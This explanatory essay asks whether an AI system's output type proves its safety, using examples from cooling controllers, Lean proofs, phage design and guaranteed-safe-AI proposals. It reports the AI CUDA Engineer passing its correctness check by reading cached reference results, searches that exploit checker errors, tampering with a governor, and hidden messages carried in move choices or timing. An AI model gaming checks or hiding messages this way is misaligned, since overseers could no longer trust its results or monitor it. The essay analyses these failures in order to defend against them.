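Even among the circuits that did oscillate, some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was unplugged. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while connected to the oscilloscope he was measuring them with, because current was flowing to ground through it.

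Each of these circuits was a valid arrangement of transistors and switches. Simulating them first would not have revealed the radio, because nobody would have thought to include the computers across the room. Bird and Layzell point out that any simulation contains only the interactions the experimenter puts in. A simulation of the real oscillators failed to oscillate, even though it included all the stray electrical effects the researchers expected.

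These were small experiments, and both searches were free to use designs that engineers normally forbid because their behaviour is hard to predict. The surprises did no harm beyond producing circuits that were useless elsewhere. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would have needed, although he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong.

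### One program for medicines and poisons

When the output is a molecule, it may end up in a human body. Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent blood clots, and people also use it to kill rats. The same molecule has both effects, depending on the dose and who takes it.

A Swiss arms-control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new drugs, to explain how the company's technology might be misused. The company's researchers had never considered the question. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), they changed one of their programs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours the program had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent, though nobody made any of them.

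The kind of output was the same before and after the change. Fabio Urbina, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the process "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The poisons had been in Y all along. The program had avoided them only because its scoring penalized them, and anyone who could edit the scoring could make it reward them instead.

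The 40,000 molecules were predicted to be toxic but not tested, and the search may have favoured molecules whose toxicity the software overestimated. The nerve agent shows that at least some of the predictions were right.

*A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a reply to the research, called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". That is a good reason to doubt that another list of poisons adds much danger. A formula can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the substance and exposes people to it, and a person intent on doing so can already choose from known poisons. But the objection is about how much danger the list adds, so knowing that the program only outputs molecules is no more reassuring than before.

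### Viruses written by a language model

A virus can make more of itself inside a suitable host, which a molecule of poison can't do. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. Their models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, work like the language models behind chatbots but learned from DNA instead of text. The researchers used ΦX174, a much-studied phage with a genome of about 5,400 letters, as a template and tested the results on harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli*.

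The researchers chose 302 genomes from thousands of candidates, managed to build 285, and found 16 that worked. A single wrong letter can disable a phage, so this 5.6% success rate is better than it sounds. From earlier experiments with random mutations, they estimated that 2.3% of genomes with up to 25 changes to their proteins would survive. Three of their five designs in that range worked. With 25 to 50 changes, almost none should have survived, but 11 out of 42 did. The models had evidently learned a good deal about which changes a phage can tolerate.

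Seven of the 16 working phages picked up small mutations while the researchers were building their genomes or starting the first infection, so the genomes they tested differed slightly from the designed ones. Some of those mutations turned out to be essential.

Several results were hard to foresee. One design replaced a protein that packs the phage's DNA with a shorter version from a distant relative. Earlier researchers had tried this swap in ΦX174 and found it lethal. King and colleagues put the design's version of the gene into ΦX174, where it was also lethal, and into a closer natural relative of the design, where it worked. Whether the gene harmed the phage therefore depended on the rest of the genome.

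The designs also contained extra stretches of DNA that matched no known natural sequence. Removing one stretch killed the phage, but removing similar ones from two other phages did not. King and colleagues write that such effects are "difficult to predict". They also could not use a phage's resemblance to natural phages to tell how well it would compete with the others.

The researchers had meant the phages to infect one strain of *E. coli*. In tests on eight strains, 15 of the 16 phages also slowed the growth of a second strain. So did ΦX174, the template for the designs, although nobody had previously linked it to that strain. The designs had therefore probably inherited the ability. None of them affected the other six strains.

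The researchers then tried a mixture of the 16 designs and ΦX174 on bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174. The mixture overcame the resistance, whereas a similar mixture of natural phages never did. The phages responsible combined pieces of two or three designs with one or two new mutations, so the model had never produced their genomes. This is promising for medicine, where resistance is a serious problem, but someone who had examined every output separately would not have examined these phages.

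Patrick Cai, a professor of synthetic genomics, called the work an important milestone but noted that the genomes were relatively small (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*). Brian Hie, who led the research, told IFLScience that the model "still definitely hallucinates" (*In a world first, scientists used AI to generate a genome*). In Stanford's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), he named greater control over the outcomes as one of the biggest open questions.

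Phages can't infect people. To reduce the risk of misuse, Evo 2's developers also kept its training data free of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. They report that this prevented the original model from designing such viruses. The model's output is still a string of DNA letters, but the precaution changes which strings it can write well.

Anyone can download Evo 2 for free. Hie accepts that people could misuse modified versions, but he argues that existing pathogens are a greater risk because they are easier to obtain and produce. He adds that tools like Evo 2 also help people defend themselves. He may well be right about today's tools. The comparison would need repeating as the tools improve, because better designs could increase the risk from misuse without making natural pathogens any harder to obtain.

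### Rating the tools

The form of a biological design tool's output is not enough to judge the tool, so tools need to be assessed one by one. RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading tools for their potential for misuse, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Thirteen were rated "Red", which indicates high concern, and 15 were rated "Amber", which means they need individual follow-up. The other 29, about half, were in neither group. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the international report of that name, gives the share of high-performing biological tools with potential for misuse as 23%, which is also the share of the 57 tools rated Red.

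RAND is building an observatory that will update such ratings as new tools appear. The ratings will depend on what each tool can do, how easily people can get it, and how they might misuse it, so two programs that both return strings of amino acids could receive different ratings. Developers will also be able to assess their own tools with a calculator, though RAND says a result won't certify that a tool is safe.

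Ratings of individual tools can miss risks that come from connecting them. Biological design programs used to require a lot of expertise, so the person reading the output was usually a trained biologist, who might notice something wrong. General-purpose AI agents can now do part of that work. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on language models could carry out initial interactions with such programs, and recommended targeted tests of the agents' ability to design things. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* that coding agents can go directly from a researcher's general instructions to using biological design tools.

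The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, argues that developers should test agents and biological tools together. An agent might eventually plan an experiment, run several tools and send the work to a cloud laboratory, where customers order experiments remotely. Each tool could produce the kind of output its makers expected, and the combination could still be dangerous. The brief also warns that further training may partly restore abilities that developers removed by filtering the data, which would weaken precautions like the one taken with Evo 2.

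Much of this is a forecast. The brief calls its findings preliminary, and Lee and colleagues tested only the first steps of such work. Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, lists poor data, the complexity of biology and the tools' inability to go beyond what they learned in training as significant limits. NTI proposes managed access, in which developers give riskier tools only to users they have verified as legitimate. This would restrict who receives the tools' outputs without changing the outputs themselves.

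### When data becomes an instruction

Whether an output is data or an instruction depends on how the recipient uses it, so saying that a system "only outputs data" doesn't show that it is safer than one that acts. For example, a text editor leaves "=2+2" as typed, but a spreadsheet calculates the answer.

At every level of a computer, the same bits can represent something or control the machine, depending on how they are used. Its memory holds numbers, some of which represent photographs or letters while others are instructions for the processor. The processor treats any number it reaches while running a program as an instruction and carries it out. Thompson's 1,800 bits could also have been a black-and-white picture 60 pixels wide and 30 high, but they became a working circuit once his equipment loaded them into the chip.

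DNA is similar. It has four possible letters, so each takes two bits to store, and a genome the length of ΦX174's fits into about 10,800 bits, far less than an ordinary photograph. The sequence does nothing on a disk, but when a laboratory turns it into DNA and puts it into a suitable bacterium, the cell uses it to make new viruses.

The change from data to instruction can also happen by accident. Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and pastes the answer into a command for its database. If someone enters text that the database runs as another command, the website may delete its own records. Programmers prevent this by sending the name separately, so the database treats the whole answer as a name whatever it contains. Customers can still type anything, but the dangerous answers are now harmless because the database handles them differently.

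The same applies to the language model that could write a computer virus when asked for a city's name. A website that only displayed the answer would show visitors the virus's code as text, but a system that ran the answer as code would run the virus.

A person can also act on text, by following a recipe or a doctor's advice. Unlike the database, a person may stop to ask whether the instruction makes sense. They lose that protection if they follow every instruction automatically, as someone might after a long run of good advice.

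### Four outputs and their consumers

The table compares four kinds of output in their ordinary uses.

| Output | Usual consumer | What it can affect | When the effects end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess move | Chess software | The position in a game | With the game |
| Chip configuration | A reprogrammable chip | Signals in the chip, nearby electronics and attached equipment | Usually when someone resets the chip, though attached equipment may already have done damage |
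| Phage genome | A laboratory, then bacteria | Bacteria that the phage can infect | When the phages run out of hosts or break down |
| Computer program | A computer | Whatever files, networks and machines the computer can reach | When every running copy stops, though changes to files may remain |

This order reflects how far the consumer carries an output's effects and how easily someone can stop them. It has little to do with how many outputs each kind contains. Thompson reset his chip before each test to clear anything the previous circuit had left behind. A laboratory can sterilise a dish of phages, but it has no comparable way to remove phages that have spread outside.

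The computer program is the hardest to place because what it can do depends so much on the computer running it. A program that runs without a network connection and can return only a single number may affect less than Thompson's circuit did. The same program on a hospital's network might be able to change patients' records or the settings of an infusion pump. Even an author who knew every line of the program would need to know where it would run before saying what harm it could do.

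## Checking individual answers before they are used

A hospital doesn't have to run every program that reaches it. It can send each one to a checker first and run only those that the checker accepts. Out of everything in Y, the hospital's computers then receive only the members of a smaller set,

A = {y in Y : the checker accepts y}.

If every member of A is in S_c, the safe set for those computers, then no output that passes the check can do more harm than the stated limit. Nobody has to foresee the output or understand how the specialist found it.

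A checker can go wrong by accepting an unsafe output or by rejecting a safe one. One that rejects everything never lets an unsafe output through, but it makes the specialist useless. Someone also has to decide what happens after a rejection. A chess website can wait for another move, but a self-driving car keeps moving after the checker rejects a steering command.

The chess website does a very simple check and rejects any illegal move. A player could name 4,032 combinations of a starting square and a different destination, but only about 35 moves are legal in an average position. A mask would stop an engine from producing illegal moves, whereas this check works on moves from any player, including a person or a language model.

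A program can determine exactly whether a move is legal, because that depends only on the move and the game so far. But an answer's safety usually depends on what happens after the consumer acts on it.

### Limits on a cooling system

Cooling the servers in Google's data centres takes a lot of electricity. In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Operators decided whether to apply them, but found this took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a later version that applied the settings automatically.

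Every five minutes, the program took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect temperatures and energy use. The program discarded combinations that broke the operators' safety rules or whose effects it couldn't predict confidently. It then sent the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre, where a local control system checked the settings against its own rules before changing anything. If the program broke a safety rule, control passed automatically to the ordinary rule-based system. Operators could also switch the program off at any time.

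When the program first took control, the data centres used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before. Nine months later the improvement was around 30%. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed that the program had learned to use winter weather to make the water colder than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The safety rules only had to set limits on the program's settings, so they didn't have to mention this method. Google deliberately made those limits narrow at first, which gave up some possible savings.

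Luo, Paduraru and colleagues explain the limits in more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They tested a related program, BCOOLER, at a university and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each test lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the existing rule-based controller running on alternate days. In hours with similar weather and demand, BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

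BCOOLER had to respect 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on what the sensors would read afterwards. A constraint on a setting is easy to enforce. If a chiller's target temperature must be between 40°F and 52°F, a program can reject 53°F by comparing two numbers. A constraint on a later reading, such as keeping the building's water supply at or below 45°F, is harder to enforce because the reading also depends on the weather, the equipment and how many people are in the building.

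To deal with this, BCOOLER used ten neural networks to predict the readings that each combination of settings would produce. It added the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average and rejected the combination if the total was over the limit. Suppose the average prediction for the water was 44.2°F. If the standard deviation was 0.5°F, the total would be 44.7°F and the settings would pass. If the networks disagreed more and the standard deviation was 1°F, the total would be 45.2°F and the settings would fail.

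So the limits on settings always held, but the limits on readings held only if the predictions were good enough. In practice, BCOOLER kept the readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. If no combination passed, the old controller took over again.

One of BCOOLER's tricks shows how much such a check depends on the sensors. The check used a sensor in the main pipe to confirm that the water supply stayed at or below 45°F. A chiller's sensor read 2°F higher, so when its target was 45°F, the main sensor showed 43°F. BCOOLER learned to set the target to 47°F, which looked too warm but brought the main reading to 45°F. This was fine if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one, but if the main sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the building would have received water at 47°F while the check showed 45°F.

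*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts BCOOLER as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. It doesn't count Google's data-centre system, because no public primary source establishes that the system works this way. A limit on settings works the same whether or not a program learns like this. A target of 53°F is out of range however the program chose it, and the check wouldn't have to change even if BCOOLER's networks retrained every day.

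### Certificates and proofs

Checking is easier when an answer comes with evidence. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not prime. You could test this by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, but if they add that 8,051 = 83 × 97, you only need one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, extra information that makes a claim easy to check. The certificate works just as well if the person guessed the factors.

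A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem. It breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can check each one by fixed rules. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that such a program can be a few hundred lines long. People can inspect those lines without understanding the proof or the system that wrote it.

Lean, the language researchers used to prove that a grammar mask was correct, checks individual answers through type checking. In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, and a proof of the theorem is a value of that type. If the value passes the type check, the theorem is true.

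An ordinary type checker passes a function that squares a number when it should double it. In Lean, a programmer can require a function that takes a number n and returns a number m together with a proof that m = 2n. Given 3, the squaring function returns 9, and there is no proof that 9 = 6. Any function that passes Lean's check must double its input, even if it uses a method nobody has thought of.

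Lean also has to be stricter than Milner's checker, which accepts programs that run forever. In Lean, a computation that never finished could count as a proof of any theorem, so proofs can only use computations that are certain to finish.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models used Lean to certify a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Waves can briefly become very concentrated, as when a circular ripple closes in on its centre. According to the conjecture, extreme focusing can't last, so at a typical moment the waves are much less concentrated than in the worst case. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019.

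The new proof covers every dimension. Its key step is a newly constructed equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn around, in every dimension. Nobody had to foresee the new equation or judge whether it looked promising, because Lean could check the finished proof.

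The models that produced the proof were general-purpose systems, not superhuman specialists, and they can output far more than proofs. When they submit a file as a proof of the conjecture, Lean accepts it only if it proves the theorem as stated. This guarantee comes from the checker, so it doesn't require a system that can only write proofs.

The specialist doesn't need to be honest either. Alex, the chess player with two lying advisers, had to judge every suggestion partly by guessing who had made it. But if a Lean proof passes the check, the theorem is true even if a liar submitted it.

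The proof can also be far too long for anyone to read. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of code in 11 days. The theorem itself can be stated in one line: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A person can check that the code states the theorem correctly and let the computer check the proof.

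Such checks can find mistakes that experts have missed. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. The 96 errors it found in 47 published papers were all minor and correctable.

A certificate helps people check an answer more than it helps them understand it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, its announcement of the local smoothing proof, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that mathematicians still have to turn into scientific understanding.

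### What the specification leaves out

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. The ternary Goldbach conjecture is that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013. It eventually filled more than 500 pages, and a formal check was complete only in November 2026. If someone translating the conjecture into Lean accidentally wrote "three odd numbers" instead of "three primes", the proof would take one line, because every such number is 1 + 1 + another odd number. Lean would accept that proof, even though it wouldn't prove the conjecture.

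Mistakes can be less obvious. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives zero if the numbers are whole numbers that can't be negative. These conventions make proofs easier to write, but a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean.

People therefore have to read the statements, which is much less work than reading the proofs. In an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a general model solved ten open problems and wrote a Lean certificate for each solution. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the translation meant reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The release also listed the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind each result. That list matters because Lean allows such assumptions, so someone could "prove" a theorem by assuming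 it.

OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger, with papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with complete Lean certificates, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some statements were easy to compare with the originals. For example, the statement of a major result about the Riemann zeta function took nine lines and used the standard library's definition of the function, which left little room for a mistake.

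Scientific American writes that Lean certification of another OpenAI proof, about the equations of fluid flow, "all but guarantees its correctness". That is fair once someone has checked that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Mathematicians have an advantage in making this check because they usually agreed on the problem long before anyone solved it.

Engineers often don't have such a statement to start from. Suppose a checker for a sorting program only tests whether the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The engineer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, and those two conditions are enough for sorting. No such short set of conditions exists for a cooling system.

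Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule, but had great difficulty listing all the rules in advance. They had never needed to before, because the old controller came with its own rules. Some of the constraints they wrote for BCOOLER conflicted, so no settings were allowed. Others ruled out settings that the old controller was using. The researchers noticed these mistakes because BCOOLER stopped producing settings or missed obvious savings. A missing constraint is harder to notice, because everything seems to work until the rule matters.

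### When no procedure can decide

Even a clear rule may be impossible for a program to check in every case. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and delete all your files if it finds one. To know whether that program will break the rule "never delete files", a checker would have to settle the conjecture.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applies this problem to AI agents. In his model, an agent repeatedly acts and observes the result, building up a history of actions and observations. A set G contains all the acceptable histories, and he assumes that the agent always has some way to stay within it. Some agents would always stay within G and others wouldn't, so by Rice's theorem no program can correctly decide for every agent whether it would.

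Checking one action at a time is much easier. Jilk describes a "deontological governor", which receives the history so far and the agent's next proposed action. It passes the action on if the history would still be in G with that action added, and otherwise substitutes an acceptable action. This works as long as a program can decide whether a given history belongs to G. The governor doesn't need to change when the agent learns something new. Data-centre cooling works similarly, with the local control system as the governor.

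The difficulty arises again when the action is to write and run another program. To check whether the action is acceptable, the governor would have to determine what that program will do, which is the kind of question Rice's theorem covers.

A checker can avoid this problem if it is allowed to reject some good programs. It can require every program to come with a proof that it obeys the rule, and reject any program without one. The search program would then fail the check, even if the conjecture is true and the files were never in danger. Milner's type checker likewise rejects some programs that would have worked. A checker that accepts only safe programs is consistent with Rice's theorem, which rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program.

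Jilk thought writing those proofs would be extremely arduous, particularly for systems that learn, because someone would have to write a new proof after every change to the code. This objection is weaker than it was in 2016 because AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs, but someone still has to decide what to prove.

### Searching for the checker's mistakes

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write faster programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. Each new program had to give the same results as a reference program, and faster programs scored higher. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Other programmers soon found that one program, listed as about 150 times faster, was really about three times slower.

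The evaluation ran the reference program first and left its correct results in memory, so a new program could pass by picking up those results without doing the calculation. When someone ran the two programs in the opposite order, the new one failed. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and said it had made the evaluation more robust.

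No one had asked the system to cheat, but a search for speed will favour any program that skips the work and still passes the test, because skipping the work is very fast. A stronger search is more likely to find such a program.

A checker's error rate on ordinary outputs may not apply to the outputs people use. Suppose a specialist produces 10,000 designs, of which 10 are unsafe, and a checker accepts every safe design and 5% of the unsafe ones. On average it accepts 9,990 safe designs and half an unsafe one, so about one in 20,000 accepted designs is unsafe.

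But people usually want one of the best designs rather than a random one, and breaking a safety limit may be a good way to get a high score. For example, a cooling system can save energy by letting the building get too warm. Suppose 8 of the 10 unsafe designs are among the 100 with the highest scores, and only those 100 go to the checker. It still misses 5% of the unsafe designs, or 0.4 on average, but it now accepts only 92 safe ones. About 0.4% of the accepted designs are unsafe, more than 80 times the previous share.

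| Designs checked | Unsafe designs | Share of unsafe designs missed | Unsafe designs accepted, on average | Safe designs accepted | Unsafe share of accepted designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 9,990 | 0.005% |
| Top 100 | 8 | 5% | 0.4 | 92 | 0.4% |
| Top 100, after a search that exploits the checker | 8 | 50% | 4 | 92 | 4% |

The last row shows what could happen if the specialist also searched for designs that pass the check, as the AI CUDA Engineer did. The 50% is only an illustration. In the worst case, the checker would miss every unsafe design near the top.

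Asking for new designs until one passes causes a similar problem, because each attempt gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. If each new unsafe design has an independent 5% chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one of 14 passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

If a second checker also misses 5% of unsafe designs, and its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, only 0.25% get past both. The unsafe share of the top 100 would fall from about 0.4% to about 0.02%. But the mistakes may not be independent. Google's cooling system checked its settings against two separate lists of rules, and if the people who wrote the two lists had overlooked the same danger, the second check wouldn't have caught it.

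A specialist that can change its checker doesn't need to find a mistake in it to get around it. Jilk notes that the rules must therefore also forbid tampering with the governor, which may make them harder to write in a form that a program can check.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous AI systems to provide the kind of evidence people expect for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They argue that testing alone can't provide that evidence. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safety measures within a day.

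The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal combines three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, showing that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model.

The chess website has a simple version of all three. Its world model is the rules of chess, its specification is that every move must be legal, and its verifier is a few lines of code. BCOOLER had a much weaker world model, since its neural networks could only estimate what the sensors would read. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5, and a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect is at level 1. Higher levels include models fully audited by human experts and models proved consistent with the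 laws of physics.

A proof about a system is only as reliable as the world model behind it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe in that model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

A cooling system that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 97% for a day but only about 0.003% for a year. Most wrong predictions would do no harm, so an accident isn't almost certain, but the proof would no longer offer much reassurance. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a reliable backup to take over.

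The specification is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, since people disagree about whether some cases count. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but a substitute that works in normal situations may fail once a powerful system optimises for it. The AI CUDA Engineer's correctness test was a substitute of this kind.

Jilk argued in 2016 that nobody could specify harm well enough to guarantee that a general AI is safe. He considers the rule "never kill a human". A developer could list the ways of killing someone, such as weapons and poisons, but the list would never be complete, and a system that gained from killing would find a method that wasn't on it. The developer could instead forbid the system from causing anyone's death, but would then have to define "cause". If a system recommends a usually safe road and someone dies in a crash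 there, it isn't obvious whether the system caused the death.

He also doubted that anyone could build the necessary world model. Even physics allows only limited prediction of some systems, and an AI that deals with people would need models of psychology and society, which are much less reliable. He concluded that people should stop talking about general AI as if they could be certain of its safety.

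In reply to this sort of objection, Dalrymple and colleagues say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model those assumptions are at least explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They also argue that accurate models must be possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself need to predict the world accurately.

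The second reply is weaker than the first. An AI could carry out a dangerous plan by predicting only the few things the plan depends on, while a verifier has to rule out every way of causing serious harm.

The verifier doesn't always need accurate predictions, though. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest covering everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The chess robot that broke a boy's finger could have had a rule to stop whenever anything came within reach of its arm. This rule wouldn't require predicting when a child will reach for a piece. It would sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily, but that hardly matters in a chess game.

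The proposal is most convincing for narrow tasks, and Jilk agrees that such methods may be useful there. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which they consider achievable soon. Its specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and a program can check each order against it.

They also describe a more ambitious system that would reject any sequence that could be used to harm human health. This would require a model of how a molecule's structure relates to disease. They note that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. A synthesiser with only the list could meet its guarantee and still make a dangerous virus that nobody had listed.

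## Which safety claims follow from knowing the kind of output

Some kinds of output need no safety check. A chess website can accept any legal move from any engine, because no legal move in a friendly game can hurt anyone. A laboratory that makes any amino acid sequence a design tool returns has to be more careful, because some sequences are toxins.

Someone who knows only that an output will belong to Y knows only what is true of every member of Y. So knowing the kind of output proves that the output is safe exactly when

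Y ⊆ S_c,

meaning that every member of Y lies in the safe set for the consumer c that will act on it. If a single member u lies outside S_c, the proof fails. A system that nearly always emitted u could have the same Y as one that almost never did.

In an essay on whether people can predict advanced AI, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly describe safety as getting outcomes that belong to a target set. They agree that nobody has to predict AlphaGo's exact next move, but someone still has to predict whether the outcomes will fall inside the set. That prediction is easy when Y ⊆ S_c.

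Suppose a program controls a hospital machine that can dispense up to ten painkillers at a time, more than four a day would be dangerous, and a missed dose does no lasting harm. The hospital could rely on the program's record of choosing sensible doses, or add a checker that refuses any number above four. It could also fit a tray that holds only four tablets and refill it once a day. The tray shrinks Y until it fits inside the safe set, so the proof no longer depends on the program.

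If the hospital relies on the program's record instead, the chance of an unsafe dose is the chance of five tablets plus the chance of six, and so on up to ten. In general,

P(unsafe) = Σ P(y), summed over every y that is in Y but not in S_c.

The kind of output determines which terms appear in this sum, but not how large they are. Estimating their sizes requires evidence about what the system tends to output.

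The tray stops working as a safeguard if a nurse refills it every hour. The machine can then dispense four tablets in the morning and four more at noon, which are safe separately but not together. The test therefore has to cover every sequence of outputs that the consumer might receive before someone can step in. In *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, an online reading group's discussion, one commenter defined a tool as an algorithm whose outputs lie in a "narrow, well-understood and obviously safe space". The commenter suggested making agents safe too, by choosing their available actions so that any combination has a safe result. That is much harder than finding actions that are safe one at a time. For example, briefly turning on a gas tap is safe, and so is striking a match, but doing one right after the other can start a fire.

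### Nine claims about an output

The table sorts some common claims by how much the kind of output does to support them.

| Claim | Does it follow from the kind? | What to watch for, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts directly only by emitting members of Y | Yes | Y must include everything that leaves the system |
| People can list hazards before it runs | Yes | The list may be incomplete |
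| People can build checks before it runs | Yes | The checks may miss unsafe outputs |
| The harm can't exceed that of the worst member of Y | Yes | This reassures only if the worst member is tolerable |
| Its outputs will be harmless in use | With an extra premise | Y ⊆ S_c, a checker that accepts only safe outputs, or evidence about what the system tends to emit |
| It will go on succeeding | With an extra premise | A good record, and future tasks that resemble past ones |
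| Its answer is correct | No | Almost every useful Y contains wrong answers |
| Its aims are benign | No | Systems with different aims can have the same Y |
| Its outputs contain no hidden messages | No | Any choice between two outputs can carry a message |

By definition, a system acts only through its outputs, but it's easy to leave some of them out of Y. A chess engine, for example, also takes time to choose each move. If it answers after either three or four seconds, the delay can convey a yes or a no to anyone timing it. The delay therefore belongs in Y, unless the software releases every move after the same fixed time.

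Knowing the format lets people prepare. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can write its screening program before any orders arrive. Its staff can also list hazards in advance, but they can be sure the list is complete only if they understand what the consumer will do with each output in Y, and Y is either small or simple enough to analyse as a whole.

The worst-case bound holds even against sabotage. If the dispenser's tray holds four tablets and a nurse refills it once a day, a hacker who takes over the dispenser still can't make it give a patient five tablets in a day. A ten-tablet tray also sets a bound, but it may be too high to keep the patient safe.

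A claim that a system is reliable depends on the premise about future tasks, because a system can stay within Y and still fail. KataGo, for example, lost to the ring attacks even though its moves were legal.

The last three claims in the table are about which member of Y the system picks and why, and we can't infer either from the kind of output. The tray doesn't make the dispenser give two tablets to a patient who needs two. A chess engine that tries to win and one that tries to keep people playing for as long as possible, so that they see more adverts, both make only legal moves, so we can't infer an engine's aim from knowing that its moves will be legal.

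A chess engine could also hide a message in its moves. Choosing freely among 35 legal moves for 40 turns would give it about 205 bits, enough for 25 characters of ordinary text, though it would play terribly. If it had two equally good moves on each turn, it could send 40 bits, or five characters, without playing any worse. The message would have an effect only if someone who knew the code read the moves. The kind of output limits how long such a message can be but can't rule one out.

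### Four systems

A chess engine that sends its moves to a website easily passes the test if the website accepts only legal moves. Nobody needs to know whether the engine plays well, what its objective is or whether it contains a bug.

The result depends on the context. If a player has staked their savings on the game, losing moves fall outside S_c. If a tournament player receives the engine's moves through a hidden earpiece, even its best moves do harm, because the player is cheating the opponent. A legality check cannot prevent this. Organisers search players for devices, which controls who receives the output rather than what the output is.

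A cooling controller is harder to judge. The operators can give every setting a range, as they did for BCOOLER, but settings that are each within range may still be unsafe in combination. Ten settings with 13 permitted values each allow about 138 billion combinations. Which combinations are safe also depends on the weather, since settings that suit a cold night might let the servers overheat on a hot afternoon. The controller would pass the test only if every permitted combination were safe in all the conditions the building might face.

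Engineers can get a useful bound without solving that problem. If the servers switch themselves off before they get dangerously hot, and the controller can't interfere with the switch, then the worst settings cause an interruption instead of a fire. As far as overheating is concerned, Y is then inside the safe set for a company that can tolerate an interruption, though it might not be for a hospital that depends on the same servers.

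A protein-design tool fails the test once a laboratory makes its outputs without checking them. Limiting the tool to shorter strings wouldn't help much, because some cone snail toxins have only 13 amino acids. A tool that fails may still be unlikely to harm anyone, but the laboratory's reasons for trusting it must come from somewhere else, such as screening, tests or evidence about which strings the tool tends to produce.

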